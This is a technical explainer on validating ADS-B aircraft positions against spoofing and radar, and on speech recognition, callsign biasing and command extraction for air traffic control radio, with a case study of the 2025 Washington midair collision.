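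The next check tests whether an aircraft could have moved as reported. *Trust the Crowd* (Jansen, Niu and colleagues, 2021) limited the change between reports in one second to 500 metres in horizontal position, 100 metres in altitude, 10 degrees in direction and 25 km/h in speed. It also predicted the next position from the reported speed and direction, and allowed the reported position to differ from the prediction by up to 100 metres.

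Such limits need testing on ordinary traffic. Jansen and colleagues set the lowest valid altitude at −3 metres, the elevation of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. But aircraft normally report pressure altitude, which can read more than 100 metres too low near sea level when the air pressure is high. On such days, the limit would reject real aircraft at Schiphol if it were applied to pressure altitude.

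Comparing reported ground speed with airspeed can expose subtler faults. EASA lists an abnormal difference between ground speed and true airspeed among the symptoms of spoofing, and PNT Labs mentions spoofed flights that reported only 60 knots at cruising altitude. With an airspeed of 450 knots, that would imply a headwind of 390 knots. Many secondary radars can request airspeed and heading from the aircraft, so this check can be done on the ground.

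### Agreement with the predicted track

A fault that stays within physical limits may still disagree with the aircraft's track. Before the tracking software uses a report, it compares the report with its own prediction, a step called gating. The comparison has to allow for the normal error in both, so the software calculates a normalised squared residual:

*d*² = *ν*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*ν*.

Here *ν* is the reported position minus the predicted one, and *S* is the covariance matrix of that difference, which combines the uncertainty of the report with that of the prediction. If the errors along the two horizontal axes are independent, the formula becomes

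*d*² = (Δ*x*/*σ*ₓ)² + (Δ*y*/*σ*ᵧ)²,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the differences along each axis and *σ*ₓ and *σ*ᵧ are their standard deviations.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a good report's score exceeds a limit *g* with probability e^(−*g*/2). A limit of 13.8 therefore accepts 99.9% of good reports. With a standard deviation of 100 metres per axis, a report 400 metres off along one axis scores (400/100)² = 16 and fails. At 370 metres it would score 13.7 and pass.

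Rejecting one good report in a thousand is usually harmless for a single aircraft, but if 200 aircraft each send one report a second, the software will reject 12 good reports a minute. It can leave these out of the tracks, but should alert a controller only after several reports from the same aircraft fail. The rejection rate is also sensitive to the assumed error. If the true standard deviation is 130 metres instead of the assumed 100, the same gate rejects 1.7% of good reports, 17 times as many.

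Gating works badly against a slow drift. Suppose a false position moves away from the true one by 20 metres each second, and the software corrects its track once a second. With the fixed gain *K* = 0.4 from the earlier tracking example, each correction removes 40% of the difference between the reported and tracked positions, and the next report adds another 20 metres. The difference settles at 20/0.4 = 50 metres, where each correction removes as much as the next report adds. The score is then (50/100)² = 0.25, far below the limit of 13.8.

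Every report passes, yet after five minutes the reported position is wrong by 300 × 20 = 6,000 metres (3.2 NM), which is more than the usual separation minimum around airports. The track is only about 30 metres behind the reported position. A tracker that also estimates velocity does worse, because its velocity estimate comes to include the false motion, and the gap between the track and the reports shrinks towards zero. Comparing position with reported speed may not help either, since both normally come from the same GNSS receiver.

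A smaller gain would make the track harder to pull away from the aircraft's true position. In this example, the drift would eventually fail the gate if *K* were below about 0.054, but the track would also respond slowly to real turns.

### Agreement with radar or multilateration

An independent sensor exposes the drift because it does not follow the false position. If the normal difference between ADS-B and radar has a standard deviation of 150 metres per axis, the 99.9% limit is 557 metres, which the drift passes after 28 seconds. A radar that turns once every 12 seconds will reveal the disagreement between 28 and 40 seconds after the drift begins, when the error is at most 800 metres (0.43 NM). If the software waits for a second disagreement to confirm the first, it needs another 12 seconds.

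This works only if the software compares the sensors' reports before merging them. ADS-B supplies many more reports than radar, so it largely determines the merged track's position. With the 100-metre standard deviation used above, the merged track would already be about 450 metres from the radar position on the radar's second rotation, 24 seconds into the drift. The gate would then reject the correct radar report and keep accepting the false ADS-B reports. Keeping a separate track for each sensor, or at least logging which sensor's reports the gate rejects, prevents this.

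When two sensors disagree, either may be wrong. A radar whose antenna is misaligned by 0.1 degrees will place an aircraft 200 kilometres away about 350 metres to one side on every rotation. Software can distinguish this error from GNSS interference by checking other traffic. If all the aircraft that one radar tracks appear rotated around it, the radar is probably at fault. If the positions reported by aircraft in one area differ from those measured by several radars, GNSS interference is more likely.

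Multilateration can test a broadcast position even with too few stations to calculate one. For stations *i* and *j*, the software compares the measured difference in arrival times with the difference that the broadcast position *x* implies:

*r* = *c*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ) − (|*x* − *s*ᵢ| − |*x* − *s*ⱼ|).

A true position gives a residual *r* near zero, apart from clock and measurement errors. If a low aircraft is between the two stations and its broadcast position is 500 metres off along the line joining them, the residual is about 1,000 metres, far more than a small clock error would cause. But a false position on the same curved surface as the true one also gives a residual near zero, so the check needs other pairs of stations to detect errors in that direction. The stations' clocks must also be independent of GNSS.

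The same principle works from space. Aireon, a US company, receives ADS-B through the Iridium satellites and sells the data to air traffic control providers. When several satellites receive the same message, Aireon uses the arrival times and frequency shifts to calculate the aircraft's position without its GNSS. It raises a flag if the broadcast position differs from the calculated one by more than about 3 NM.

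PNT Labs, a testing group in Australia, describes three incidents using data that Aireon supplied. In July 2025, an aircraft over Myanmar appeared for about four minutes in airspace that Melbourne controls, more than 3,000 miles from its true position. In September 2024, an aircraft's position jumped twice near Townsville, Australia, for 15 and 30 seconds. In August 2024, the broadcast position of another aircraft on approach to Lima moved into line with a parallel runway. PNT Labs reports that Aireon's check flagged all three incidents.

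The paper is in effect a vendor's account. It gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, and neither can be calculated from three chosen successes. In the Lima case, PNT Labs does not explain what exceeded the 3 NM threshold, although a sideways shift between parallel runways is much smaller than that. A 3 NM threshold is useful for finding aircraft that appear in the wrong country or ocean, but it is too coarse to protect separation of 3 or 5 NM and would take more than four and a half minutes to flag the 20-metre drift.

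### Learned detectors

Researchers have also used examples to train software to recognise false data. In the 2021 study, Jansen and colleagues checked which receivers picked up each message. If an aircraft broadcasts a false position, the receivers that pick up its messages may not be those that normally cover the claimed place. The team divided European airspace into squares about 10 kilometres wide and trained decision trees, a simple form of machine learning, on a day of messages from 729 volunteer receivers.

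To simulate GPS spoofing, the team turned recorded tracks away from their true course by 1 to 45 degrees. When the software averaged its outputs over five minutes, it detected 65% of the 1-degree cases and 99.5% of the 45-degree cases within an hour. The median detection delays were about 42 and 6 minutes, respectively. At 480 knots, an aircraft with a 1-degree error would be about 5.8 NM from its reported position after 42 minutes.

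Jansen and colleagues report no false positives, but they set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among their 1,000 normal test tracks. Those tracks could not trigger an alarm, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in new traffic. The method was an early demonstration that receivers can check one another, but it was far too slow to keep aircraft safely apart.

Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, tested two newer types of neural network on the content of the reports. A transformer compares all the reports in a sequence with one another, while an extended long short-term memory network (xLSTM) processes them in order and retains information from earlier ones. The team first trained both to predict the next report in genuine traffic from the OpenSky Network, a volunteer receiver network. They then trained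 both to detect tampering, using flights altered by adding 82 feet to the altitude, 1.9 knots to the speed or 1 degree to the heading with each successive report.

For comparison, they trained three older methods and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal traffic and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. The table shows how well each method separated genuine from altered data. The detection rate is the share of altered cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine cases flagged. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

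| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 81.1% | 51.1% | 0.698 |
| Decision tree | 85.2% | 14.3% | 0.854 |
| Random forest | 89.7% | 11.9% | 0.889 |
| Autoencoder | 90.1% | 1.2% as printed | 0.891 |
| Transformer | 92.6% | 8.7% | 0.920 |
| xLSTM | 98.4% | 1.8% | 0.982 |

The autoencoder's false positive rate is inconsistent with its precision of 89%. With equal numbers of genuine and altered cases, the rate should be about 11%.

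When the networks also had to name the type of tampering, xLSTM reached an F1 of 0.989 and the transformer 0.943. The team then tested both on a fault that was not in their training data, in which an aircraft's position froze and its speed fell to zero. xLSTM's score dropped to 0.910 and the transformer's to 0.832. Even a simple physical check would catch this fault, because an airliner cannot stop in mid-air.

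Those scores come from tests with balanced classes, whereas real tampering is rare. Suppose one sequence in 10,000 is false, and a detector finds 99% of false sequences and wrongly flags 1.2% of genuine ones, as xLSTM did in the test with several types. It would produce about 120 false alerts for each correct one. Such a detector could trigger an automatic comparison with radar, but it should not alert controllers directly.

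Speed is another limitation. xLSTM took 7.26 seconds to classify a sequence and the transformer 2.1 seconds, though Ngamboé and colleagues had not optimised either for speed. Each sequence also contains 50 reports, which take about eight minutes to arrive at OpenSky's ten-second intervals. An altitude drift of 82 feet per report exceeds the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation after about two minutes. The networks may flag a sequence before all 50 of its reports are altered, but the scores do not measure how soon.

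### From simulated tampering to real interference

A detector that scores well on simulated tampering may do worse on real interference, because each simulation leaves clues that real interference may not. Ngamboé and colleagues simulated drifts in altitude, speed or heading, but never in position. In their heading drifts, the heading turns steadily while the aircraft's positions continue in a straight line, and a detector can learn to spot the contradiction. GNSS spoofing changes the position, and often the speed and direction too, so we can't tell from their test whether xLSTM would detect the position drift in the worked example.

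Jansen and colleagues did the reverse, changing the positions but leaving the speed and direction as they were. Their software could detect this by comparing the positions with the speed and direction, but a real attacker may change all three consistently.

The problem is greater in the study by Ahmed et al., whose best model reached 98% accuracy. They took 180,716 genuine messages from OpenSky but generated 163,490 malicious ones in a simulator. A model could score well by learning to tell simulated messages from OpenSky ones, without learning anything about tampering.

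Liu and colleagues came closer to testing on real events. They trained an image-recognition network mostly on 5,000 simulated days of traffic, then used it to outline areas of jamming around Cyprus in 2020 and Denver in 2022. Its outlines overlapped the known areas by 60% and 80%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. However, the team also used real data in training, and each place had only one source of interference in a fixed position. The result suggests that simulation can help map jamming, which usually lowers NIC, but it provides little evidence about spoofing that leaves NIC high.

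Park and colleagues used only real traffic. Their method found 250 groups of anomalies while the GPS warning was in force, none in the four weeks before it and 19 in the four weeks after. An earlier method found 47 during the warning, 56 before it and 30 after it, so the new one matches the warning period much better. But a warning that covers a region for weeks does not show which reports were false, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate or false alarm share. The method also examines only apparent speeds above 650 metres per second, so it would miss a drift that adds only 20 metres per second.

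A better test would use recordings of real interference from areas where radar tracks can show which ADS-B positions were wrong. It would also keep some regions and dates out of the training data. Until a detector passes such a test, its results on simulated tampering justify investigating it further but not relying on it.

### Faults that remain difficult

Interference can affect many aircraft at once. On 5 January 2026, Park and colleagues found anomalies on 6 of the 14 aircraft that crossed an area in South Korea with a radius of about 32 kilometres. Had all 14 been there together, 48 of the 91 possible pairs would have included one affected and one unaffected aircraft, and the displayed distance between them could have been wrong. If interference shifts every aircraft by the same amount, the distances between them stay correct, and a check that only compares neighbouring aircraft cannot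 detect the error. The extra work for controllers comes when they are already busier, because interference also leads to unexpected deviations and more requests for headings from the ground, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL. A safety case therefore cannot treat false positions as rare, separate events.

In some areas, ADS-B is the only source. Oceans and remote land may have no radar, and even in Europe, the network that Jansen and colleagues used had the three receivers their method needs over only 63% of the area. Without an independent source, a slow drift can pass every check described here. The software should then mark the position as unverified, rather than valid or faulty, and leave the choice of safe spacing to rules designed for that case. Pilots can provide some of the missing evidence. The July 2026 update to EASA's safety bulletin (2026) includes standard phrases for pilots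 and controllers to use during interference.

The checks can also reject correct reports. An airliner that banks 30 degrees at 480 knots will be about 400 metres to the side of its predicted straight path after 12 seconds. With the 100-metre standard deviation used earlier, the next radar report scores more than 16 and fails the gate. If the software keeps predicting straight flight, later reports will fail by even more and it will lose track of the aircraft. Raising the standard deviation to 150 metres would make the gate accept this report, but also false reports up to 557 metres from the predicted position.

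Trackers reduce the risk of mistaking a real turn for a fault by running models of straight and turning flight side by side. They can also keep rejected reports to start a provisional track. If the next two radar reports fit the turn, the software switches to that track. Collecting them takes 24 seconds, longer than two airliners flying head-on need to close a 5 NM gap. During that time, the AI should treat both positions as possible, since the pilot may be turning sharply to avoid another aircraft.

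## Recognising speech on a noisy shared radio channel

Controllers give most of their instructions by voice, so an AI that follows the traffic also depends on speech recognition. Better recognition software can correct a word the recogniser gets wrong, but it cannot recover one that the radio fails to deliver.

### What the radio does to speech

Aviation radios carry the human voice only up to roughly 2,500 to 3,400 hertz, depending on the channel, and much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above that. "Five" and "nine" share a vowel and differ only in their consonants, which is one reason pilots and controllers say "niner".

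Engines, wind and static add noise to radio messages. *Contextual Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) points out that most earlier research used good recordings from a few airports, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels, which means the speech had about 100 times the power of the noise. On a live channel, the ratio changes unpredictably with the weather, the cockpit and the surroundings.

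People also start talking before the transmitter is fully on, which clips the first syllable or two. Controllers usually begin with the callsign, so clipping tends to damage the words that identify the flight. "Norwind four one two" may come through as "four one two", which could also fit another airline's flight. Pilots and controllers also shorten callsigns on purpose, and they talk fast.

Accents and local names make the task harder for software that learned from other speakers. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that the Singapore air force built for training controllers. General-purpose recognisers did badly on Singaporean-accented aviation speech, and the worst made more errors than there were words spoken. The team also had to teach its own software local place names.

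### The words that the Washington helicopter crew did not receive

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The final report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes two separate losses of speech on the helicopter's radio.

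Nearly two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling runway three three". Interference made this sound like "for runway three three" to the crew. The sentence they heard seemed complete, but it lacked the word that described the jet's curved approach.

Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller said, "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J." PAT25 was the helicopter's callsign, and a CRJ is the type of jet involved. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during this message, and the radio could not receive while transmitting. According to the final report, the crew did not receive the words "two five pass behind that". NTSB (2026) testimony from February lists only "pass behind that" as blocked. NTSB (2026) slides for the board meeting show the remaining words as "PAT…CRJ" and state that the controller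 did not know part of the message had been blocked.

If the block lasted only as long as the switch was pressed, the controller spoke those five words at more than six words a second, about twice the speed of ordinary conversation. At that speed, even a very short block can remove a whole instruction.

Two seconds after the controller's message, the instructor pilot replied that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning the crew would keep clear of the jet by eye. The controller approved. The reply fitted the conversation but did not repeat the instruction to pass behind.

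The NTSB attributes the collision to more than the radio. It concludes that the two radio losses, together with confusing lights and the lack of an integrated traffic alert in the helicopter, likely reinforced the crew's belief that the jet was one of those approaching another runway. It also criticises the routine reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft in that airspace.

A speech recogniser connected to the controller's microphone could have transcribed the instruction perfectly, because that audio contained every word. An equally accurate recogniser in the helicopter could have produced only "PAT" and "CRJ". A transcript of what the controller said is therefore not evidence that the crew received it, and software that records a clearance should treat it as unconfirmed until the pilot reads it back.

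A separate ground receiver could in principle detect a second signal while the controller is transmitting. The NTSB reports that no system in use shows controllers when two people transmit at once, and it recommends technology that would alert controllers, crews or both. The FAA has had a standard since 1994 for equipment that prevents simultaneous transmissions from blocking a channel, but only one manufacturer has received design approval under it. In 2012 the agency announced plans to cancel the standard, but it withdrew them in July 2025 because of this accident.

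### From audio to text

A recogniser first has to find the parts of the audio that contain speech. A detector that is too sensitive passes on noise, while one that is too strict cuts off the quiet beginnings of speech, which the radio may already have clipped. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, also sometimes produces text when nobody is speaking. Chew and colleagues therefore set their detector to a high confidence threshold of 0.85 and keep a little extra audio around each stretch of speech. Before this step, their software filters out sound below 150 hertz and reduces noise with a neural network.

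The software then has to separate the speakers. A direct line from the controller's headset isolates the controller's voice, but pilots still share the received audio. If the software misses a change of speaker, it can merge a clearance with its readback. A controller's "Descend flight level two four zero" followed by a pilot's "two two zero" may then look like the controller correcting a slip.

Next comes the acoustic model, which cuts the audio into short slices and estimates how well each possible word fits the sound. A language model estimates how likely the words are to occur together. The recogniser looks for the word sequence *W* with the highest combined score for the audio *X*:

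score(*W*) = log *P*(*X* | *W*) + *λ* log *P*(*W*).

The first term measures how well the phrase fits the sound, and the second measures how likely the phrase is. The weight *λ* sets how much the language model influences the result. Whisper also combines evidence from the sound with the likelihood of the wording, but it learns both in a single network.

These expectations help more with ordinary words than with numbers. A language model can predict "level" after "descend flight" even if static covers the word. It cannot reliably predict whether "four zero" or "one zero" follows "flight level two", because controllers use both. The language model therefore corrects many errors that would have done little harm, while recognising the digits depends largely on the acoustic model.

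### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

*S* is the number of words the software substitutes, *D* the number it omits, *I* the number it inserts and *N* the number spoken. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%.

Suppose the controller says, "Norwind four one two, turn left heading two seven zero, descend flight level two four zero." That is 16 words.

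| What the recogniser gets wrong | Word error rate | Result if software uses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Omits "flight level" | 2/16 = 12.5% | The meaning is still clear |
| "two one zero" for the level | 1/16 = 6.25% | A cleared level 3,000 feet too low |
| "right" for "left" | 1/16 = 6.25% | A turn in the wrong direction |
| "four seven two" for the callsign | 1/16 = 6.25% | Both instructions recorded for another flight |

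The harmless transcript has twice the error rate of the dangerous ones. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a test environment for detecting conflicts between aircraft, similarly criticises word error rate for measuring a transcript's accuracy but not how its errors affect pilots and controllers in a critical event. Such events are also rare, so they have little effect on an average error rate.

Callsigns are especially vulnerable to single-word errors. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) notes that a spoken callsign usually has three to eight words and that one wrong word makes the whole callsign wrong. If a recogniser had an independent 15% chance of getting each word wrong, it would get a four-word callsign right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). This is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster in bad transmissions and some words are easier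 to recognise than others. A provider should measure errors in callsigns, levels, headings and runways separately.

The correct transcript can be uncertain. The NTSB had separate groups transcribe the two cockpit recordings from the Washington accident, and it warns that their versions of a transmission may differ because of static, blocking or interpretation. In one place, investigators could not decide whether a pilot had said "yeah" or "kinda". Test sets made from poor recordings have similarly uncertain transcripts, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a recogniser's accuracy.

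### Live radio and simulator speech

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *ATCCaps*, a collection of 203 hours of real radio traffic. They tested a version of Whisper already adapted to air traffic control, without training it further. Its word error rate was 14.9% on the ATCCaps test set and 20.0% on UWB-ATCC, a separate public collection. The errors often involved long callsigns, place names and densely packed instructions.

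Older results show how much adaptation can help. In 2024, van Doorn and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper, continuing its training on air traffic control speech. Chew and colleagues report that its word error rate fell from 24.0% to 16.7% on ATCO2, a large collection of live radio. On ATCOSIM, which contains clean speech from simulations, the fine-tuned model reached 1.2%. The improvement on ATCOSIM is uncertain because Chew and colleagues give the original model's rate there as 16.74%, the same as the fine-tuned rate on ATCO2, which may be a copying error.

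| Speech | Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ATCOSIM, clean simulation | Whisper fine-tuned in 2024 | 1.2% |
| ATCCaps test set, live radio | Whisper already adapted to air traffic control | 14.9% |
| ATCO2, live radio | Whisper fine-tuned in 2024 | 16.7% |
| UWB-ATCC, live radio | Same adapted Whisper as for ATCCaps | 20.0% |
| Singaporean-accented aviation speech | Whisper fine-tuned for ASTRA | 23.5% |
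| Singaporean-accented aviation speech | Worst general-purpose recogniser | 107.8% |

A word error rate of 1.2% means about one wrong word in 84, while 16.7% means one in six. Simulator speech has no static, fading, clipped starts or overlapping transmissions. Its sentences also tend to be more regular, and a small collection repeats many of the same speakers, callsigns and places. A recogniser that does well on ATCOSIM may therefore have learned air traffic control vocabulary but not how to handle degraded radio audio.

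Even the live results may be too favourable. Li and colleagues built their test set from human-transcribed ATCO2 recordings, but kept only those containing a full callsign. This excludes transmissions with shortened or missing callsigns, which are likely to be harder to use. It also means the 14.9% is not directly comparable with the 16.7% from 2024.

The recogniser may also have been trained on some of the same material. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a smaller Whisper model from the same developer, which has a word error rate of 15.1%, was fine-tuned on ATCO2 and UWB-ATCC. If the developer used the same data for the larger model, neither of Li and colleagues' tests shows how it would perform in an unfamiliar sector. Their results also combine controllers and pilots, although a controller's voice from a headset should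 be much clearer than a pilot's over the radio.

### Training on radio speech

Fine-tuning has the best-documented effect on the whole transcript. In the 2024 result on ATCO2, it cut word errors by 30%. In Singapore, the fine-tuned recogniser's error rate of 23.5% was far below that of the worst general-purpose model, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit because other general-purpose models did better. Chew and colleagues trained their recogniser mostly on synthetic speech. The 23.5% doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, because their software also favours 200 local names, procedures, callsigns and easily confused words.

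The choice of training recordings can leave gaps in what a speech recogniser learns. Li and colleagues started with about 5,000 hours of ATCO2 audio and kept only 4% for training and validation. Their filter required a signal-to-noise ratio above 10, a duration of at least one second and a recognisable callsign. It took most of its valid callsigns from ADS-B records, so it probably removed many transmissions involving aircraft absent from those records. A recogniser trained on what remained would have few examples of the noisiest speech or of aircraft missing from surveillance data.

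Using a language model to produce more training text brings another risk, which is that the new text may not preserve the numbers. Li and colleagues had a model write extra descriptions of the recordings, then used them to train a system that checks whether a callsign matches a recording. The extra text raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.1% on ATCCaps but lowered it from 76.8% to 76.0% on UWB-ATCC. Only 52% of the descriptions in the enlarged set preserved the numbers. This may be tolerable for retrieving old recordings, but a recogniser that has to get headings and levels right should learn from the words actually spoken.

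Developers can also mix noise into clean training speech so that the software learns to recognise the same words in worse conditions. The benefit of this is less well documented than that of fine-tuning. To measure it, developers would need to train the same model with and without the added noise and compare both versions on live radio. If they test with the same artificial noise used in training, they may only show that the model has learned that noise.

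### An experiment with five levels of noise

Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, added noise during testing instead of training. They studied airports without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions to one another on a common frequency. They wrote scenarios for Half Moon Bay Airport in California and gave each aircraft's pilot a different synthetic voice.

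Whisper transcribed speech with white noise added at 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75% of the speech signal. Three open language models (Qwen 2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) then used the transcript and a weather report to classify each of 94 scenarios as normal, a warning or a hazard. Qwen's performance stayed fairly stable at all five noise levels. Mistral and Gemma improved slightly at low noise, then declined and levelled off. Normal traffic remained the easiest category to recognise, while results for warnings and hazards varied more.

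The small improvement at low noise may be chance, since each scenario accounts for more than one percentage point of accuracy. The results were also stable but not very good. Without added noise, examples or step-by-step reasoning, Qwen scored 0.687 on this three-way task, where 1 is perfect. Gemma scored 0.663 and Mistral 0.560. All three did better when they only had to tell normal traffic from dangerous traffic, with Qwen scoring 0.964, Gemma 0.898 and Mistral 0.856.

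The noise experiment measured classifications, not word error rate. A language model can recognise that two aircraft are approaching the same runway even if the transcript contains several mistakes, because pilots repeat their positions. But a controller usually gives a new level only once, and one wrong digit changes it. The result is encouraging for reviewing traffic after the event, but it provides little evidence on whether software could safely fill in a cleared level.

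White noise is steady and has equal power at all frequencies. A real radio adds fading, distortion, bursts of static and engine noise concentrated in particular frequencies. White noise also doesn't reproduce clipped starts, a second speaker or the way people change their voices in a loud cockpit. Darrell and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic recordings cannot fully reproduce the noise, accents and irregular timing of live radio. An average noise level also doesn't describe gaps like the one in the Washington accident, where the helicopter crew received the beginning and end of the instruction to pass behind the jet but not the middle.

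### Favouring callsigns in the sector

A recogniser can also use information from outside the audio. Only a limited number of aircraft are likely to be on the frequency at any moment, and surveillance data usually shows which ones. Software can favour the callsigns of those aircraft. This technique, called callsign biasing, has five steps.

1. It takes the callsigns of nearby flights from the surveillance system. These arrive in a compressed form, such as NWD412 for Norwind 412.
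2. It converts each one into the ways people might say it, such as "Norwind four one two", "Norwind four twelve" or just "four one two". *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021) includes all the variants because the software cannot know which one the speaker will use.
3. The acoustic and language models produce a lattice, a network of possible words with a score for each path through it.
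4. The software adds a bonus to paths that contain a callsign on the list, then selects the path with the best total score.
5. If the selected callsign is still not on the list, some systems replace it with the closest one that is. They measure closeness by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other.

*A two-step approach to leverage contextual data* (2022) combines the bonus with the later correction. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) reports that, on two test sets of live radio, the bonus improved callsign recognition by 15.0% and 12.8%, and recognition of the whole transmission by 3.4% and 2.4%.

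These are relative improvements, so a 15% improvement would reduce a 20% error rate for words in callsigns to 17%, not 5%. The gain is useful but leaves most of the errors in place. The lists in these tests averaged 140 and 214 entries. Performance generally begins to decline above about 1,000 entries, because when almost everything gets a bonus, the bonus no longer separates likely callsigns from unlikely ones.

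### What happens when the list is wrong

Biasing assumes that the surveillance list is correct. Suppose a controller calls Norwind 412 over a noisy channel while Norwind 472 is also in the sector. From the audio alone, the recogniser gives 412 a probability of 60% and 472 a probability of 25%. The software then multiplies the probability of every listed callsign by five and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

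| Callsign | Audio alone | Both flights listed | 412 missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwind 412, the one spoken | 60.0% | 68.2% | 30.0% |
| Norwind 472 | 25.0% | 28.4% | 62.5% |
| Others, none listed | 15.0% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

Biasing strengthens the correct answer when the list is complete, but changes it to the wrong one if Norwind 412 has dropped out of the surveillance data. The wrong answer also gets a slightly higher confidence score (62.5%) than the correct answer got from the audio alone (60%), so a simple confidence threshold may not catch the mistake.

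The replacement step can cause the same error even when the recogniser gets every word right. If Norwind 412 is missing from the list, the step changes the callsign to Norwind 472, which differs by one digit. *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* treats a command as invalid if its callsign does not match any aircraft on radar. This rule is reasonable when surveillance is complete, but it rejects correct speech when there is a gap in the data.

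A false aircraft or a swapped identity can also make the recogniser choose the wrong callsign. Suppose the controller says Norwind 412, but from the audio alone the recogniser scores 472 at 45% and 412 at 35%. If only 412 is on the list, biasing raises its score to 1.75, above 0.45 for 472, and corrects the error. If a false track adds 472 to the list, its score rises to 2.25 and the recogniser chooses it instead of 412.

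A lost ADS-B signal can cause a common-cause failure, in which an aircraft disappears from the traffic picture and the transcript assigns its instructions to another flight. Biasing can also hide evidence of the fault. A call from an aircraft that is not on the display shows that the display is incomplete, but the software may change the callsign to one already displayed.

Designers can reduce the risk by building the callsign list from flight plans and handovers as well as current tracks, and by keeping a callsign on it for some time after its track disappears. They should also keep the transcript produced without biasing, because a different callsign in the biased version is a specific reason to doubt the result. When surveillance data is degraded, the software should reduce the bonus for listed callsigns and stop replacing unlisted ones.

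A fair test has to include these faults. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* also tested a version that favoured only the correct callsign, to find the best that biasing could achieve. A safety test should instead remove the correct callsign from the list, leave similar ones on it, and count how often the recogniser identifies the wrong flight.

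## Turning words into a clearance and knowing when to ask again

Before software can fill in a display or check for a conflict, it has to turn the transcript into a structured record of callsign, command type, value and conditions. This step, called command extraction, can fail even when the speech recogniser gets every word right. Some transmissions also have more than one possible meaning, so the software needs a rule for when to ask for clarification.

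### The same clearance in 26 words and in 13

Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues explain the task in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* with an example from the HAAWAII project. A controller slows a British Airways flight (spoken callsign "speed bird") and passes it to the tower, and the pilot repeats everything in half as many words.

| Part of the clearance | Controller | Pilot | Extracted meaning |
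|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | "speed bird two zero zero zero" | "speed bird two thousand" | BAW2000 |
| Speed | "reduce one eight zero knots" | "one eighty" | 180 knots |
| Condition | "until DME four miles" | "to DME four" | Until 4 NM on the distance-measuring equipment |
| Next controller | "contact tower" | "tower" | Contact the tower |
| Frequency | "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" | "one eighteen seven" | 118.700 MHz |

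A word-by-word comparison would find differences in every row, although the readback is correct. HAAWAII's readback monitor therefore compares the extracted records.

Software can easily miss a condition attached to a clearance. One Icelandair flight was told "on conversion normal speed", which meant it should change speed only when it switched from flying by Mach number to flying by indicated airspeed, possibly twenty minutes later. Until the developers added a rule for "on conversion", the software ignored the phrase and recorded a clearance that took effect at once.

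### Hand-written rules and learned models

HAAWAII tried two ways of extracting commands. In one, developers write rules that connect phrases to commands, such as "reduce" followed by a number and "knots". Words that fit no rule go unused, which happened to about 10% of the words in the London recordings. In the Icelandic recordings, it happened to 15% of controllers' words and 19% of pilots' words. Most unused words are probably harmless, but one Icelandic transmission included an unused "thirty eight" that could have meant flight level 380. An unused number is a good reason to mark a record as incomplete.

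The other way treats extraction as translation. The team adapted T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to write out the commands from a transcript and up to five likely callsigns. They trained it on a million examples, made by inserting new callsigns and values into real transmissions. The rule-based software labelled those transmissions, so the model may have learned some of the software's mistakes.

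The table shows the share of commands that each method extracted correctly.

| Speakers | Word error rate | Rules | Learned model | Rules, perfect transcript | Learned model, perfect transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London controllers | 2.8% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| London pilots | 7.1% | 79.9% | 75.2% | 91.5% | 83.6% |
| Icelandic controllers | 2.9% | 92.3% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 86.4% |
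| Icelandic pilots | 10.4% | 71.3% | 66.4% | 88.3% | 78.9% |

The rules did better in every comparison, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Helmke and colleagues attribute this to expert knowledge of rare commands, which might not have appeared in the learned model's eight hours of source recordings. The model also sometimes produced nonsense from a straightforward clearance. Engineers can trace a wrong result from the rules to a line of code, which should make approval easier. However, the learned model needs less manual work to adapt to a new airport, and more data could narrow the gap.

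### How much recognition and interpretation each lose

The results on perfect transcripts show roughly how much of the loss comes from recognising the speech and how much from interpreting it. For London pilots, the rules failed to extract 20.1% of commands correctly from recognised speech and 8.5% from perfect transcripts. Recognition errors therefore account for about 11.6 points of the loss (58%), and interpretation for the other 8.5. For London controllers, interpretation accounts for slightly more than half of the loss, 3.6 points out of 6.8. For Icelandic controllers it accounts for 6.1 points out of 7.7, so a better recogniser would hardly help them.

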